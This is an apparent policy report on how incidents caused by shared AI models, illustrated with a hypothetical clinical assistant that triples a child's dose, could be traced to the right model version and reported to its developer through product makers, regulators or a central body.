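Suppose the clinical assistant's model triples a particular dose once in 200 attempts. The product maker sends the developer the original notes and reference table, and an engineer tries them 20 times. There is a 90% chance that all 20 answers will be right, so the engineer may close the report as impossible to reproduce. The engineer would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

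Checking the repair takes just as much work. If the developer retrains the model and gets 600 correct answers in a row, it can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below 1 in 200. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 correct answers. A computer can easily run and check that many doses because each has a right answer, but 30,000 replies to a child are much harder to check.

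These tests also cover only one set of notes. Retraining could fix the error for this reference table but not for a slightly different one, or make the model worse at something else. Apache's first fix was incomplete too, but its engineers could read the code and see what still needed fixing.

Fixes can reach users much faster with hosted models than they did with Log4j. Log4j's users had to update their software one by one, and some never did. A developer that corrects a model on its own servers can move all its customers to the new version within days, except for those who have paid to keep an old one. Telling Log4j's maintainer was quick, but repairing the products that used it took years. With a hosted model, most of the time may be spent getting the report to the developer and reproducing the fault.

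### The burden on maintainers

Many open-source maintainers already receive more security reports than they can handle. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in billions of devices. In July 2025 he wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had identified a real vulnerability, and that about 20% looked like worthless AI-generated text. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for half an hour to three hours. In January 2026 the curl project stopped paying rewards for reports, hoping to receive fewer bad ones. Nick Wellnhofer, then the unpaid maintainer of the widely used library libxml2, announced in June 2025 that he would treat security reports like any other bug reports, because they took him several hours a week.

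The Cyber Resilience Act could add to this, since 500 manufacturers that use the same library and scanning tool may all find the same flaw in the same week. The exemption for flaws that the maintainer already knows about should prevent many duplicates once a flaw has a public CVE number. It will help less while the flaw is still private, because a manufacturer cannot look up whether somebody else has reported it. The final guidance also tells manufacturers to use the maintainer's own reporting channels, where the maintainer can specify what a report must contain.

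Industry groups are right that model developers face the same problem of volume. But the largest developers have revenue, paid staff and AI tools that can group similar reports. They could also ask product makers for the model version, the exact input and output, and how often the error appeared in, say, 200 attempts. A report with those details would take minutes to sort. A small hospital or a parent could not supply this information, so developers would have to ask only product makers for it and accept much less detailed reports from everyone else.

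## Identifying which model was involved

A developer can investigate a report only if someone works out that its model was involved. In a medical incident, the hospital and the patient rarely know which model was involved, and even the product maker may not know which version answered a particular request. The best evidence is a record that the product saves at the time of the request, because developers often delete their logs within about a month and later tests may run on a newer version. Showing that the model caused the failure takes separate experiments, even when its identity is certain.

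### Why the name is often missing

A product maker may want to keep its supplier secret from competitors, or may be selling another company's model under a new name. The AI company Writer says it built its Palmyra x6 model on another company's model, but has not named a base for the earlier Palmyra X5. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, compared X5's answers with those of 93 other models, and the closest match was Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba. Parikh points out that similar answers do not prove that one model came from the other. If X5 was built on Qwen3 235B, reports naming Palmyra and reports naming Qwen could concern the same fault.

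Product makers can also lose track of the version. Many request a model by an alias, a name that points to whichever version is current. Google switches the version behind its "latest" aliases at each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, which documents the alias of that name, lists no dated version that a customer could lock in. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to the alias in June, August and October 2026. A report that identified the model by its alias would be of little use without the date.

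Sometimes the product's maker cannot find out which model version was involved. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a company with a vehicle-search assistant described trying to identify the version behind an alias. The version field in each response repeated the alias. The company then sent seven prompts to the alias and to two known versions. One version reproduced five of the alias's answers exactly and the other reproduced four, so neither was a match.

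Fixed model names are more reliable, but a model's behaviour can still change while its name stays the same. Each of Anthropic's current model names refers to one version whose weights never change, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that changes to the software around the model, such as safety filters, can slightly alter its behaviour. A larger change came on 25 September 2026, when OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. OpenAI had released both models three days earlier and did not rename them after the fix. If a clinical assistant built on one of these models had misread a photographed dosing chart that week, an investigator would need the date of the error to know whether the bug could have been responsible.

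One product may also use several models, for example one to find the reference text and another to draft the order. Some product makers buy access to models through a gateway that sends each request to one of several hosts. When Parikh sent ten requests for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick through the gateway OpenRouter, four apparently went to a host running Google's Gemma 4 instead.

Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 connections to well-known models sold by three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. A maker that had bought such a connection would name Gemini on an incident form in good faith, and Google might look for a fault in a model that had never received the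 request. The three resellers may not be typical, and a failed check suggests substitution but doesn't prove it.

When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can download, compress, retrain or rename a copy. No register records who has done so.

### Records that the product maker can keep

The simplest remedy is a field on the incident form for the product maker to enter the model and version. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that requires both, with a separate entry for each system that may have contributed. When information is uncertain, they want reporters to mark each item as known, estimated or unknown. If the maker has only an alias, it should add the exact time of the request so that the developer can look up the version. The field records what the maker believes it was using, so the entry will be wrong if a reseller has deceived the maker about the model.

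A bill of materials for AI would list a product's models alongside its other software components. For a downloaded model, the list can include a hash, a short code calculated from the file. If two makers list the same hash, they almost certainly have the same file. But retraining a model even slightly produces a completely different hash, so a maker that retrains one would also have to name the original. A maker that uses a model on the developer's servers has no file to hash, so it can list only the name it was given.

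Such a list shows what a product contains, but not which model answered a request on a particular day. It would be most useful for finding other products that may share a fault someone has already found.

An identifier attached to the AI system itself could be tied more closely to the incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes IDs for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks. Each ID would mark one instance of an agent, meaning the agent as it runs for a particular user with its own history and tools. The ID would link to information about that instance, such as certificates of what it may do. A separate process would connect the agent to a person or company, and could reveal that identity only to authorised parties.

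If the clinical assistant printed such a code on every draft order, a nurse could copy it onto a report without knowing anything about AI. An investigator could then look up the model, and the maker would not have to reveal its supplier publicly. But this would work only if the maker included the model's version in the linked information and kept it current. Agent IDs are also useful only if other parties recognise them, as Chan and colleagues note.

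### How long the logs last

The developer's records could confirm what the maker reports. Many AI services return an identifying number with each answer, which the developer can use to find the original request in its logs. However, those logs may no longer exist.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may include prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have prompts and answers left out of these logs. Customers who want their data stored in Europe must use one of four arrangements that limit what OpenAI keeps or who can read it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic also deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, but may keep them for two years if its safety classifiers flag a breach of its usage policy. A wrong dose in an ordinary-looking order probably wouldn't trigger those classifiers.

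The official deadlines for device reports are too slow to ensure that the developer still has the request. Suppose the assistant drafts the order on day 0 and the hospital learns of the injury on day 2. If the hospital takes its full 10 work days to tell the product maker, the maker hears on about day 16 and has until day 46 to report to the FDA. The developer may have deleted the request on day 30, so the maker would have to contact the developer within two weeks of hearing from the hospital to save it. A bug report might be enough, because Anthropic keeps data associated with customers' feedback for five years.

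Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer normally stores no prompts or answers. It may still have usage records that show which model a customer's account called and when. These records could confirm which model was involved, but an engineer couldn't use them to reproduce the error. In Europe, a developer might therefore have to report an incident to the AI Office without the inputs and outputs that its final report should contain.

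Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The retained data could also help after accidents, but Anthropic doesn't always receive it. When a customer buys the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's equivalent, the cloud company keeps the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also describes an arrangement in which eligible customers keep the data in their own storage.

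The product maker should therefore save its own copy of the input, the output, the model version and the request number. Medical privacy makes this harder but not impossible. Anthropic offers companies that handle American patient data an arrangement based on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and says these companies do not also need zero retention.

### Inferring the model from its answers

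If nobody kept a record, investigators can question the model and compare its answers with those of known models. Parikh's method shows how this works. Parikh had put one-word questions such as "Name a smell" to 94 models, each eight times, and counted their answers. To identify an unknown model, Parikh asks it the same questions and gives each known model a score:

score = sum of log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

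- n is how often the known model gave the same answer to that question.
- N is how many answers Parikh has from the known model for that question.
- V is the number of different answers that all the models gave to it, plus one.

Suppose the unknown model answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, and V is 20. A known model that gave this answer six times out of eight scores 6.1/10, or 0.61. One that never gave it scores 0.1/10, or 0.01. That answer alone makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second. The model with the highest total over all the questions is the best match.

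Other researchers use different material. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a classifier on the style of ordinary conversations. Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses single-token answers (a token is a word or part of a word), mainly to check whether a service is running the model it claims to run. LLMmap, an earlier method that Parikh summarises, relies on eight specially written questions.

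| Method | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh, 10 answers | Pick the exact model from 94 | 54.5% correct |
| Parikh, 40 answers | Pick the exact model from 94 | 92.5% correct |
| LLMmap, 8 questions | Pick the version from 42 | Over 95% correct |
| White and colleagues, a few turns of conversation | Pick the model from 6 | 98% correct |
| *One Token Is Enough* | Check a claimed model, with 165 in the study | 7.3% errors in each direction |
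| *One Token Is Enough* | Name the model's family | 59.5% correct |

These results come from favourable conditions. Every method that picks from a list works only if the right model is on it, and Parikh notes that an unlisted model would match its nearest relative. Product makers also add their own instructions to models. A one-sentence instruction lowered the accuracy of Parikh's method by 6 to 16 percentage points, and a clinical assistant's instructions might run to several pages. The assistant might also refuse to name a smell, and the investigator would then need the maker's help to question the model directly.

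Timing is a bigger problem. A test in November identifies the model answering in November, which may not be the one that drafted the order in October. An investigator could examine the saved order, but a few lines of dosing instructions contain much less evidence than a conversation.

Checking a claim about which model was used is more realistic than identifying an unknown model, but false alarms are still common. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 connections and 40 of them serve the wrong model. A test with false-positive and false-negative rates of 7.3% would catch about 37 of the 40, but it would also flag about 70 of the 960 genuine connections. About two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, so the regulator would need further evidence before accusing anyone.

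Parikh used several kinds of evidence to audit 96 connections on OpenRouter and found that 92 matched the advertised model. One connection listed as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers typical of Gemma 4, called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and had billed token counts that exactly matched Gemma 4's. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not explain the token counts. Another connection looked like an older model, probably because its host had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. An incident record should therefore include the model's settings as well as its name.

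Token counts alone are weak evidence of which model was involved. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test that was perfect during development. On new data, it could judge only half the cases, and it found only half the related pairs among the cases it could judge. More generally, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) concludes that a model's outputs are a less reliable guide to its ancestry than its internal workings.

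Investigators can examine a model's internal workings if they have its weights. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes REEF, a method that compares the internal activity of two models on the same inputs to see whether one is a retrained or compressed copy of the other. Developers can also train a model to give a set reply to a secret prompt, which could help them recognise copies. If the clinical assistant's maker had downloaded and retrained a model without recording its origin, a regulator could ask for the retrained weights and have an expert compare them with those of the likely originals.

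### Did the model cause the wrong dose?

Suppose the records establish which model drafted the order. The error could still have started elsewhere, and each possible cause would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model | The error recurs with the same inputs and version, but not with another model |
| The maker's instructions | The error stops when engineers change only the instructions |
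| The retrieved text | The passage was wrong, out of date or ambiguous, and a clearer one stops the error |
| The interface | The model's saved answer has the right dose, but the screen showed a different one |
| The user | The doctor entered the wrong weight or changed a correct draft |

The interface and the user are the quickest to check, because investigators only have to compare the saved answer with the draft on the screen and the signed order. Here all three contain the same tripled dose, and the child's weight is correct, so the doctor missed the error but did not introduce it.

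Because the answers vary, investigators must rerun the case many times and compare how often the error occurs under different conditions to separate the other causes. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B produced 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 attempts, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Some models don't offer that setting, and OpenAI doesn't let customers adjust it for GPT-6 Astra.

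Suppose the product maker runs the child's case 2,000 times with each combination of two models and two versions of the reference text. The new text says explicitly that the daily amount must be split into three doses. The table shows the number of tripled doses.

| | Original text | Clearer text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 0 |
| Another developer's model | 0 | 0 |

The error occurs only when the original model is used with the original text, so neither is the sole cause, and the maker could stop it by changing either. The developer still needs to know about the error, because its other customers may use reference texts with similar wording. If the second model had also made about 10 errors, the text would look like the main problem, although the two models might share a weakness.

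The investigators should also test changes to the instructions, since adding a sentence about daily amounts might prevent the error too. Whatever they change, they need the original version of the model. Anthropic retires each version on its own schedule, and once a version is retired, a customer may have to ask the developer to run the test.

To protect the patient's privacy, the maker should remove the child's name and other identifying details before sending the notes to the developer. It should then check that the error still occurs, because even small changes to a prompt can affect the answer.

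A form with room for only one cause would lose much of this. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework for AI agent failures that distinguishes system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as the agent's tools), and errors (such as misinterpreting a request). The overdose involved a misreading and an ambiguous text, so a useful form would let the investigator record both.

### One fault, many incidents

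A fault in a shared model can cause harm in many places, and it is unclear whether that makes one incident or many. Suppose three clinical assistants at seven hospitals make the same misreading, injuring 12 children, and hospitals, parents and product makers send in 20 reports. Someone could fairly count this as one, three, seven, 12 or 20 incidents, depending on whether they count faults, products, hospitals, injuries or reports.

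The right number depends on the purpose. The developer needs one entry on its list of repairs. A regulator needs the count of 12 injuries to decide how urgent the problem is, and an analyst needs it to calculate a reporting ratio. The number of reports is useful mainly for finding duplicates. The right number for a legal threshold is harder to determine, because a law that applies to harm from "a single incident" may treat 12 connected injuries very differently from 12 separate ones.

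A practical solution would be to keep a separate record for each injury and give records with the same suspected fault a shared number, as a CVE number connects reports of one software flaw. If investigators later found that a display error in one assistant had caused four of the injuries, they could remove those four from the group and still keep their records. Wrong drafts that nurses caught could share the same number but be counted separately, so that hundreds of near misses did not hide the injuries.

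The group also needs a start and an end. Sidhu and colleagues note that the "end date" in the European Commission's template could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For a shared model, these could be months apart, because some product makers will keep using the old version after the developer has corrected it. The group should stay open until every product maker has stopped using the old version. If the next version still triples doses, it belongs in the same group.

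### What the public databases record

Two public systems already collect AI incidents across fields. One, the AI Incident Database, accepts reports of harm or near harm in which someone alleges that an AI system played a part. It relies largely on news coverage, so it can name the exact model only when a source has done so. The database hosts several classification schemes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, one records a system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". This is a good way to handle uncertainty, but a technology label such as "transformer neural network" would fit almost every current language model. Nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

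The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria and puts more weight on how people were using the system. Sidhu and colleagues report that it covers how independently the system acted and whether several systems interacted. It also covers whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and lets the reporter describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. These criteria suit the overdose well because the text and the model both contributed. But a developer would still need the exact model version and the original inputs to reproduce the error.

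### A minimal record

A record for tracing a shared fault can be much shorter than these frameworks. It can leave out the model's architecture and release date, for example, because anyone who knows the exact version can look them up or ask the developer. The hospital would supply only the product's name, the time and the harm, and the product maker would add the rest. The full input and output contain medical details, so the record should give their location instead of reproducing them.

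The table shows such a record for the wrong-dose incident, first as the product maker might send it within days of hearing from the hospital, and then as it might look after the investigation.

| Field | First report | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Product and release | Clinical assistant, release 4.2, with its device identifier | Unchanged |
| Time of the request | 12 October 2026, 09:42 UTC | Unchanged |
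| Model and developer | The developer's name and the alias the product used | Unchanged |
| Exact version | Unknown | September version, which the developer confirmed from the time and request number |
| Route to the model | Directly from the developer, with no reseller | Unchanged |
| Request number | Copied from the product's log | Matched to the developer's log |
| Settings and instructions | Default settings, instruction set 17 | Unchanged |
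| Other models and documents | A search model; a children's dosing table | The search model found the correct table, but its wording was ambiguous |
| Input and output | Held by the product maker | Copy without personal details sent to the developer |
| What went wrong | The draft gave the full daily amount three times a day | Unchanged |
| Harm | Kidney damage to one child | Unchanged |
| Suspected cause | Unknown | The model misread the ambiguous table: 10 errors in 2,000 reruns, and none with clearer text or another model |
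| Shared fault number | None | Assigned, with two similar cases from other products |

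## Who should pass the reports on

A short record of the overdose, listing the model's exact version and where the product maker stores the inputs, would let the developer's engineers investigate if someone sent it to them. The product maker could do so, or the FDA could forward the reports it receives. A central body could collect reports from every field and look for shared faults, or developers could search public databases for failures of their own models.

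Hardly any law makes anyone responsible for passing the reports on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules in 20 jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. It identifies 27 provisions that require or recommend some reporting of serious incidents, though ten jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. Each provision covers one organisation's reporting on its own model, product or service. None requires anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare failures across models, and none creates a body to do so. The closest provision directs one supervisor to find out which models its firms use.

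The study leaves out the United States. Illinois, California and New York require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", according to LawAI, a legal think tank. New York's reporting system must collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. That list does not include the product or the model version.

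Proposals in Congress have followed the same pattern. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary from July 2026, describes a draft bill under which large frontier developers would report incidents to a centre at the Commerce Department. The July version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden state rules on incident reporting but left state rules for deployers in place, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. States could probably still have required product makers to notify developers. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and it would no longer override stronger state laws, as Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026).

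### The product maker tells the developer

In the simplest design, the product maker sends the record directly to the developer. The maker decides when its suspicion is strong enough, and nobody else in the chain can complete the record. Product makers also hear about problems that regulators never see. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had a problem with a product. Of these, 81% told the retailer or service provider and 26% told the manufacturer, but only 10% told a government agency.

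However, the maker may never suspect the model, or may prefer to keep its suspicion to itself. Its contract may also restrict what it can share. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts in London, reports that deployers see real-world effects that developers never see, but that confidentiality terms typically stop each company from seeing the other's data. Each can then plausibly claim that the harm started elsewhere. The paper relies on expert opinion rather than a survey of contracts, so it doesn't show how common such terms are.

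A developer could solve the problem by adding a notification clause to its standard terms, which could reach thousands of product makers without new legislation. The clause would need a low trigger, such as serious harm and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed, because a maker that first had to prove the cause would report too late. In return, the developer should promise to keep its logs of the request and tell the maker what it finds. Otherwise the maker would take a legal risk by reporting and get nothing for it. The developer would also have to enforce the clause against its own customers.

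A law would be more dependable. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to tell suppliers about security flaws, and a similar duty could cover injuries and other serious harm. That duty would have to override confidentiality terms. The Future Society recommends voiding non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to stop people reporting AI hazards to the authorities, and reports to a supplier would need the same protection. Many product makers buy a model through a cloud company and have no contact at the developer, so the law should also require the cloud company to pass reports on to the developer.

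The nearest proposal comes from research on security flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 48% of model providers ran programmes for receiving reports of AI flaws, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. It recommends that companies that build products on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or disclose which AI services they use, so that researchers can report to the provider themselves. For the overdose, forwarding would work much better, because a hospital that knew the developer's name would still not have the request number.

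### The sector regulator forwards the report

If the FDA forwarded the reports, its staff would decide which ones to send and would first have to ask the product's maker which model it had used. A law could instead make forwarding automatic, as it is for consumer complaints in the United States. Reports would then reach the model's developer even if nobody suspected the model, but many of them would have nothing to do with it.

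*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the governor's request, comes closest to this design. It suggests combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and sharing them with the agencies with authority over the relevant field. Most information would therefore go from developers to sector regulators. But the report also suggests letting an agency pass anonymised findings to other companies when it thinks other developers could benefit.

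In the hypothetical case, the finding might be that a clinical assistant read a daily dose as a single dose and tripled it. Engineers could test their model on dozens of dosing tables without knowing which hospital was involved, although they couldn't look up the original request. The FDA could also send the finding to every major developer, an advantage over a private notice from the maker because models from different developers may share a weakness. The California report points out that prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others.

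A regulator can forward only the reports it receives under its own rules. Schwab and colleagues found eight provisions that route AI incidents through older reporting channels, such as those for cyber incidents or suspected financial crime. This has advantages, since the regulator already knows the firms and has powers over them. But firms may not have to report an AI failure that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment.

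Regulators' powers also tend to cover the product but not the underlying model. Schwab and colleagues counted 97 provisions in sector-specific rules, of which only four treated the foundation model itself as something to evaluate, and none of the four was enforceable. A device regulator could send a developer a convincing report and have no way to make the developer respond.

### A central body pools the reports

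A central body would receive copies of incident reports from all the sector regulators. Legislators would decide which reports it gets, and its analysts would decide which patterns to investigate and whom to warn. If reports about the overdose, the wrong balances and a dangerous toy all involved the same model, an analyst could check whether the incidents had a common cause.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose a system of this kind for the United States. In their "federated" arrangement, a central authority would set minimum requirements and each agency would adapt them to its own field. For example, the FDA could keep its device form and add a few standard fields that the road safety regulator also uses.

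The system is "hybrid" because it combines mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. The product maker would have to report the child's injury. A nurse who caught a similar error could report it voluntarily, and the parents could use a public channel. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and tell AI companies what it learned. Dixon and Frase reached this design after reviewing healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. They found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They left the exact report fields to later work, so the proposal does not specify whether a report must name the underlying model.

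In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane recommends a smaller start. He expects Britain's existing regulators to collect some incident reports but probably miss new kinds of harm from the most capable models. The government would begin by reporting failures in its own use of AI and asking regulators where the worst gaps are. It might then set up a pilot database in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which could eventually collect all the regulators' reports. This would be easier to launch than the CSET system, but the overdose report would stay with the medicines and devices regulator until the database started collecting that regulator's reports.

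Wei and Heim describe two existing systems that a central body could copy. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center accepts reports of events such as environmental damage and railway accidents and sends each one to the right agency, so the person reporting doesn't have to know who is responsible. A similar centre for AI could take a nurse's report, ask the product's maker which model it uses, and contact the model's developer. In pesticide reporting, local systems pass information to state and national ones. Wei and Heim explain that the lower levels can filter out reports with no wider relevance, so that national bodies can concentrate on severe incidents and general lessons.

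But filtering reports by severity could remove the evidence that incidents share a fault. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) developed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. Sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots would have looked too minor as individual incidents. They qualified only because one criterion groups incidents with the same root cause before anyone judges their severity. The researchers designed the criteria and chose the cases themselves, so the test illustrates how a threshold can fail but can't show how often existing thresholds do.

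If nurses at 40 hospitals each caught a wrong dose recommended by an AI system, and the FDA passed on only injuries, the central body would receive none of these reports. Regulators would do better to send a few fields about every incident, including the model version and the type of error, and the full file only when the harm is serious. Analysts could then group similar incidents, including those that caused no injury.

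Gomez and colleagues also recommend watching for unusual changes in ongoing harms, as banks do with fraud losses. Suppose pharmacists normally correct five in every 100,000 doses that a model drafts, and the figure rises to 20 after an update. The central body would have good reason to call the developer, even if nobody had been hurt.

Such a body could take years to become useful. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The California report cites an estimate that running the system would cost billions of dollars over ten years, but expects the benefits to be larger. A new reporting system for AI could also add to an already large set of requirements. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies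 already had at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of which overlapped.

### The developer searches for reports

Developers could also look for the reports themselves, as signatories to the EU Code of Practice promise to do in Commitment 9. This requires no new law, but developers would miss every confidential report. They would also decide how thoroughly to search, and they have some reason to limit the search because they may have to report any serious fault they find.

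A better channel for incoming reports would reduce the need to search. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location, but on most forms reporters give only the model's name or enter the rest as free text. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when several models might have the same flaw.

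FLARE-AI is their open-source alternative. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has about 30. When the reporter names a model, the software suggests its developer and other suitable recipients, such as security agencies and incident databases. It then sends the same report to every recipient the reporter selects.

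A nurse reporting the overdose could skip the questions about attackers but wouldn't be able to name the model. The product maker could, so FLARE-AI might work well for makers notifying developers. However, it doesn't produce the official forms that regulators require, and Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through AI supply chains.

A developer that finds a fault may still not warn its competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share some safety information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). But the agreement covers national security and public safety risks, such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so a misread dosing table would probably not qualify. In its brief on frontier AI incidents, GovAI recommends requiring developers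 to plan how they will fix failures, checking that they do, and making sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

### How soon the developer would hear

Speed matters because the developer may delete the original request on day 30. In the earlier timeline, the product maker hears of the injury on day 16 and the FDA hears of it on day 46. The table adds plausible delays for each route.

| Route | Assumed delay | Developer hears by |
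|---|---|---|
| Product maker tells the developer | 3 days after the maker hears | Day 19 |
| FDA forwards the report | 14 days to identify the model and send the report | Day 60 |
| Developer searches a public database | 30 days until publication, then a weekly search | Day 83 |
| Central body pools reports | 30 days until the next summary, then 30 days to confirm a pattern | Day 106 |

Only the direct notice reaches the developer before it deletes its record of the request. Reports sent by the other routes could still lead to a repair if the product maker had saved its own copy of the inputs and outputs. A central body could also find a fault that no single maker had recognised and so could not have reported directly.

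Combining these two routes therefore makes sense. The product maker would complete one record and send it to the developer at once and to the sector regulator by the usual deadline. The regulator would copy the main fields to the central body. Even if the maker didn't suspect the model, the central body might notice the same error in other products and contact the developer.

### Confidentiality

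Sending a report upstream could expose a patient's medical details or a company's secrets. Product makers have a particular reason to worry, because a model developer may also sell competing products. A report might give the developer the instructions a rival has spent months refining, along with a list of that rival's failures.

The maker can usually remove patient details before passing a report on. Trade secrets are harder to remove, because the maker's instructions to the model may have caused the error. But when a model runs on its developer's servers, those servers have already processed the instructions and the notes, so the main new information in the report is that the answer hurt someone. The contract can restrict who may read the report and let the developer use it only to investigate and correct faults.

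For reports that go to a wider group, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests research into anonymisation, aggregation and access controls. Companies could then share details with trusted peers or a coordinating body without exposing private information about their models or operations. For instance, a central body could tell all developers about the misread dosing table but give the full file only to the one whose model was involved.

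Regulators may have no legal power to disclose what a company has told them. Legislators can give them that power, as they did for consumer complaints in the United States. They could also let regulators order the product maker to notify the developer. The FDA, for example, would then disclose nothing, and could ask the maker for proof that it had sent the notice.

### Liability and unproven blame

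Wei and Heim list legal uncertainty and fear of liability among the most common reasons people give for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also deliberately keep fewer records.

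Protecting people who report safety problems can bring in many reports, as American aviation shows. Pilots and other staff can report problems to NASA, which removes their names. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish the people who filed them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a similar scheme, so promising confidentiality may not be enough. Wei and Heim think AI developers may resemble the railway companies more than the airlines, partly because the developers compete so fiercely.

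GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. The protection should be limited. It would be reasonable not to treat a notice as an admission of fault, and perhaps to keep the notice itself out of court. But an injured child's family should still be able to obtain the original order, the logs and the test results. Companies already use confidential settlements and court orders to hide product defects, as Wei and Heim point out, and a broad safe harbour would give them another way to do it.

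Penalties can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite research on US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, perhaps because companies took more care. But fear of punishment discourages candour, so Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible. The notice to the developer could be used for learning, and the report to the FDA for holding companies responsible.

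Developers may object that product makers will blame the model for their own mistakes. Some will, so a notice should describe the model as a suspected cause, and nobody should publish the accusation before an investigation. If the maker blames the model and the developer blames the maker's instructions, an independent body could rerun the case to settle the dispute. The investigation agency Dixon and Frase propose could do this for the most serious incidents. For the rest, the two companies would have to share their results.

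### Too many reports

Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitoring already produces many alerts that people must check, and notices from thousands of product makers would add more. The California report recommends limiting the volume by starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later.

GovAI recommends the opposite for frontier developers. It wants their mandatory reports to include near misses. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. If a shared fault injured 12 children, there might be 3,600 other wrong doses that somebody caught. Reporting each of these separately would make it hard to find the 12 reports that matter most, but ignoring them would mean waiting for injuries.

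For sector reports, the two recommendations are compatible if product makers report near misses as numbers. A maker could send a full record within days of a serious injury and a monthly count of corrected errors for each model version. The developer would have 12 files to read and a table showing whether the error was becoming more common. Unlike a hospital, the maker could produce much of that table automatically by comparing the assistant's drafts with the orders that doctors signed. Someone would still have to check a sample, because doctors also change drafts for reasons other than errors.

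### Models that nobody can recall

A report to the developer might seem pointless when the faulty model is a downloaded copy, which the developer can't correct or switch off.

By contrast, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should cover the whole supply chain through which companies deploy a model, because open weights make it harder for developers to observe incidents. The memo, written at Cornell University, responds to New York's law, which concentrates on the developers of the largest models. It also calls for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and for strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. Such standards matter because a developer that profits from a model shouldn't be the only one to decide whether it is faulty.

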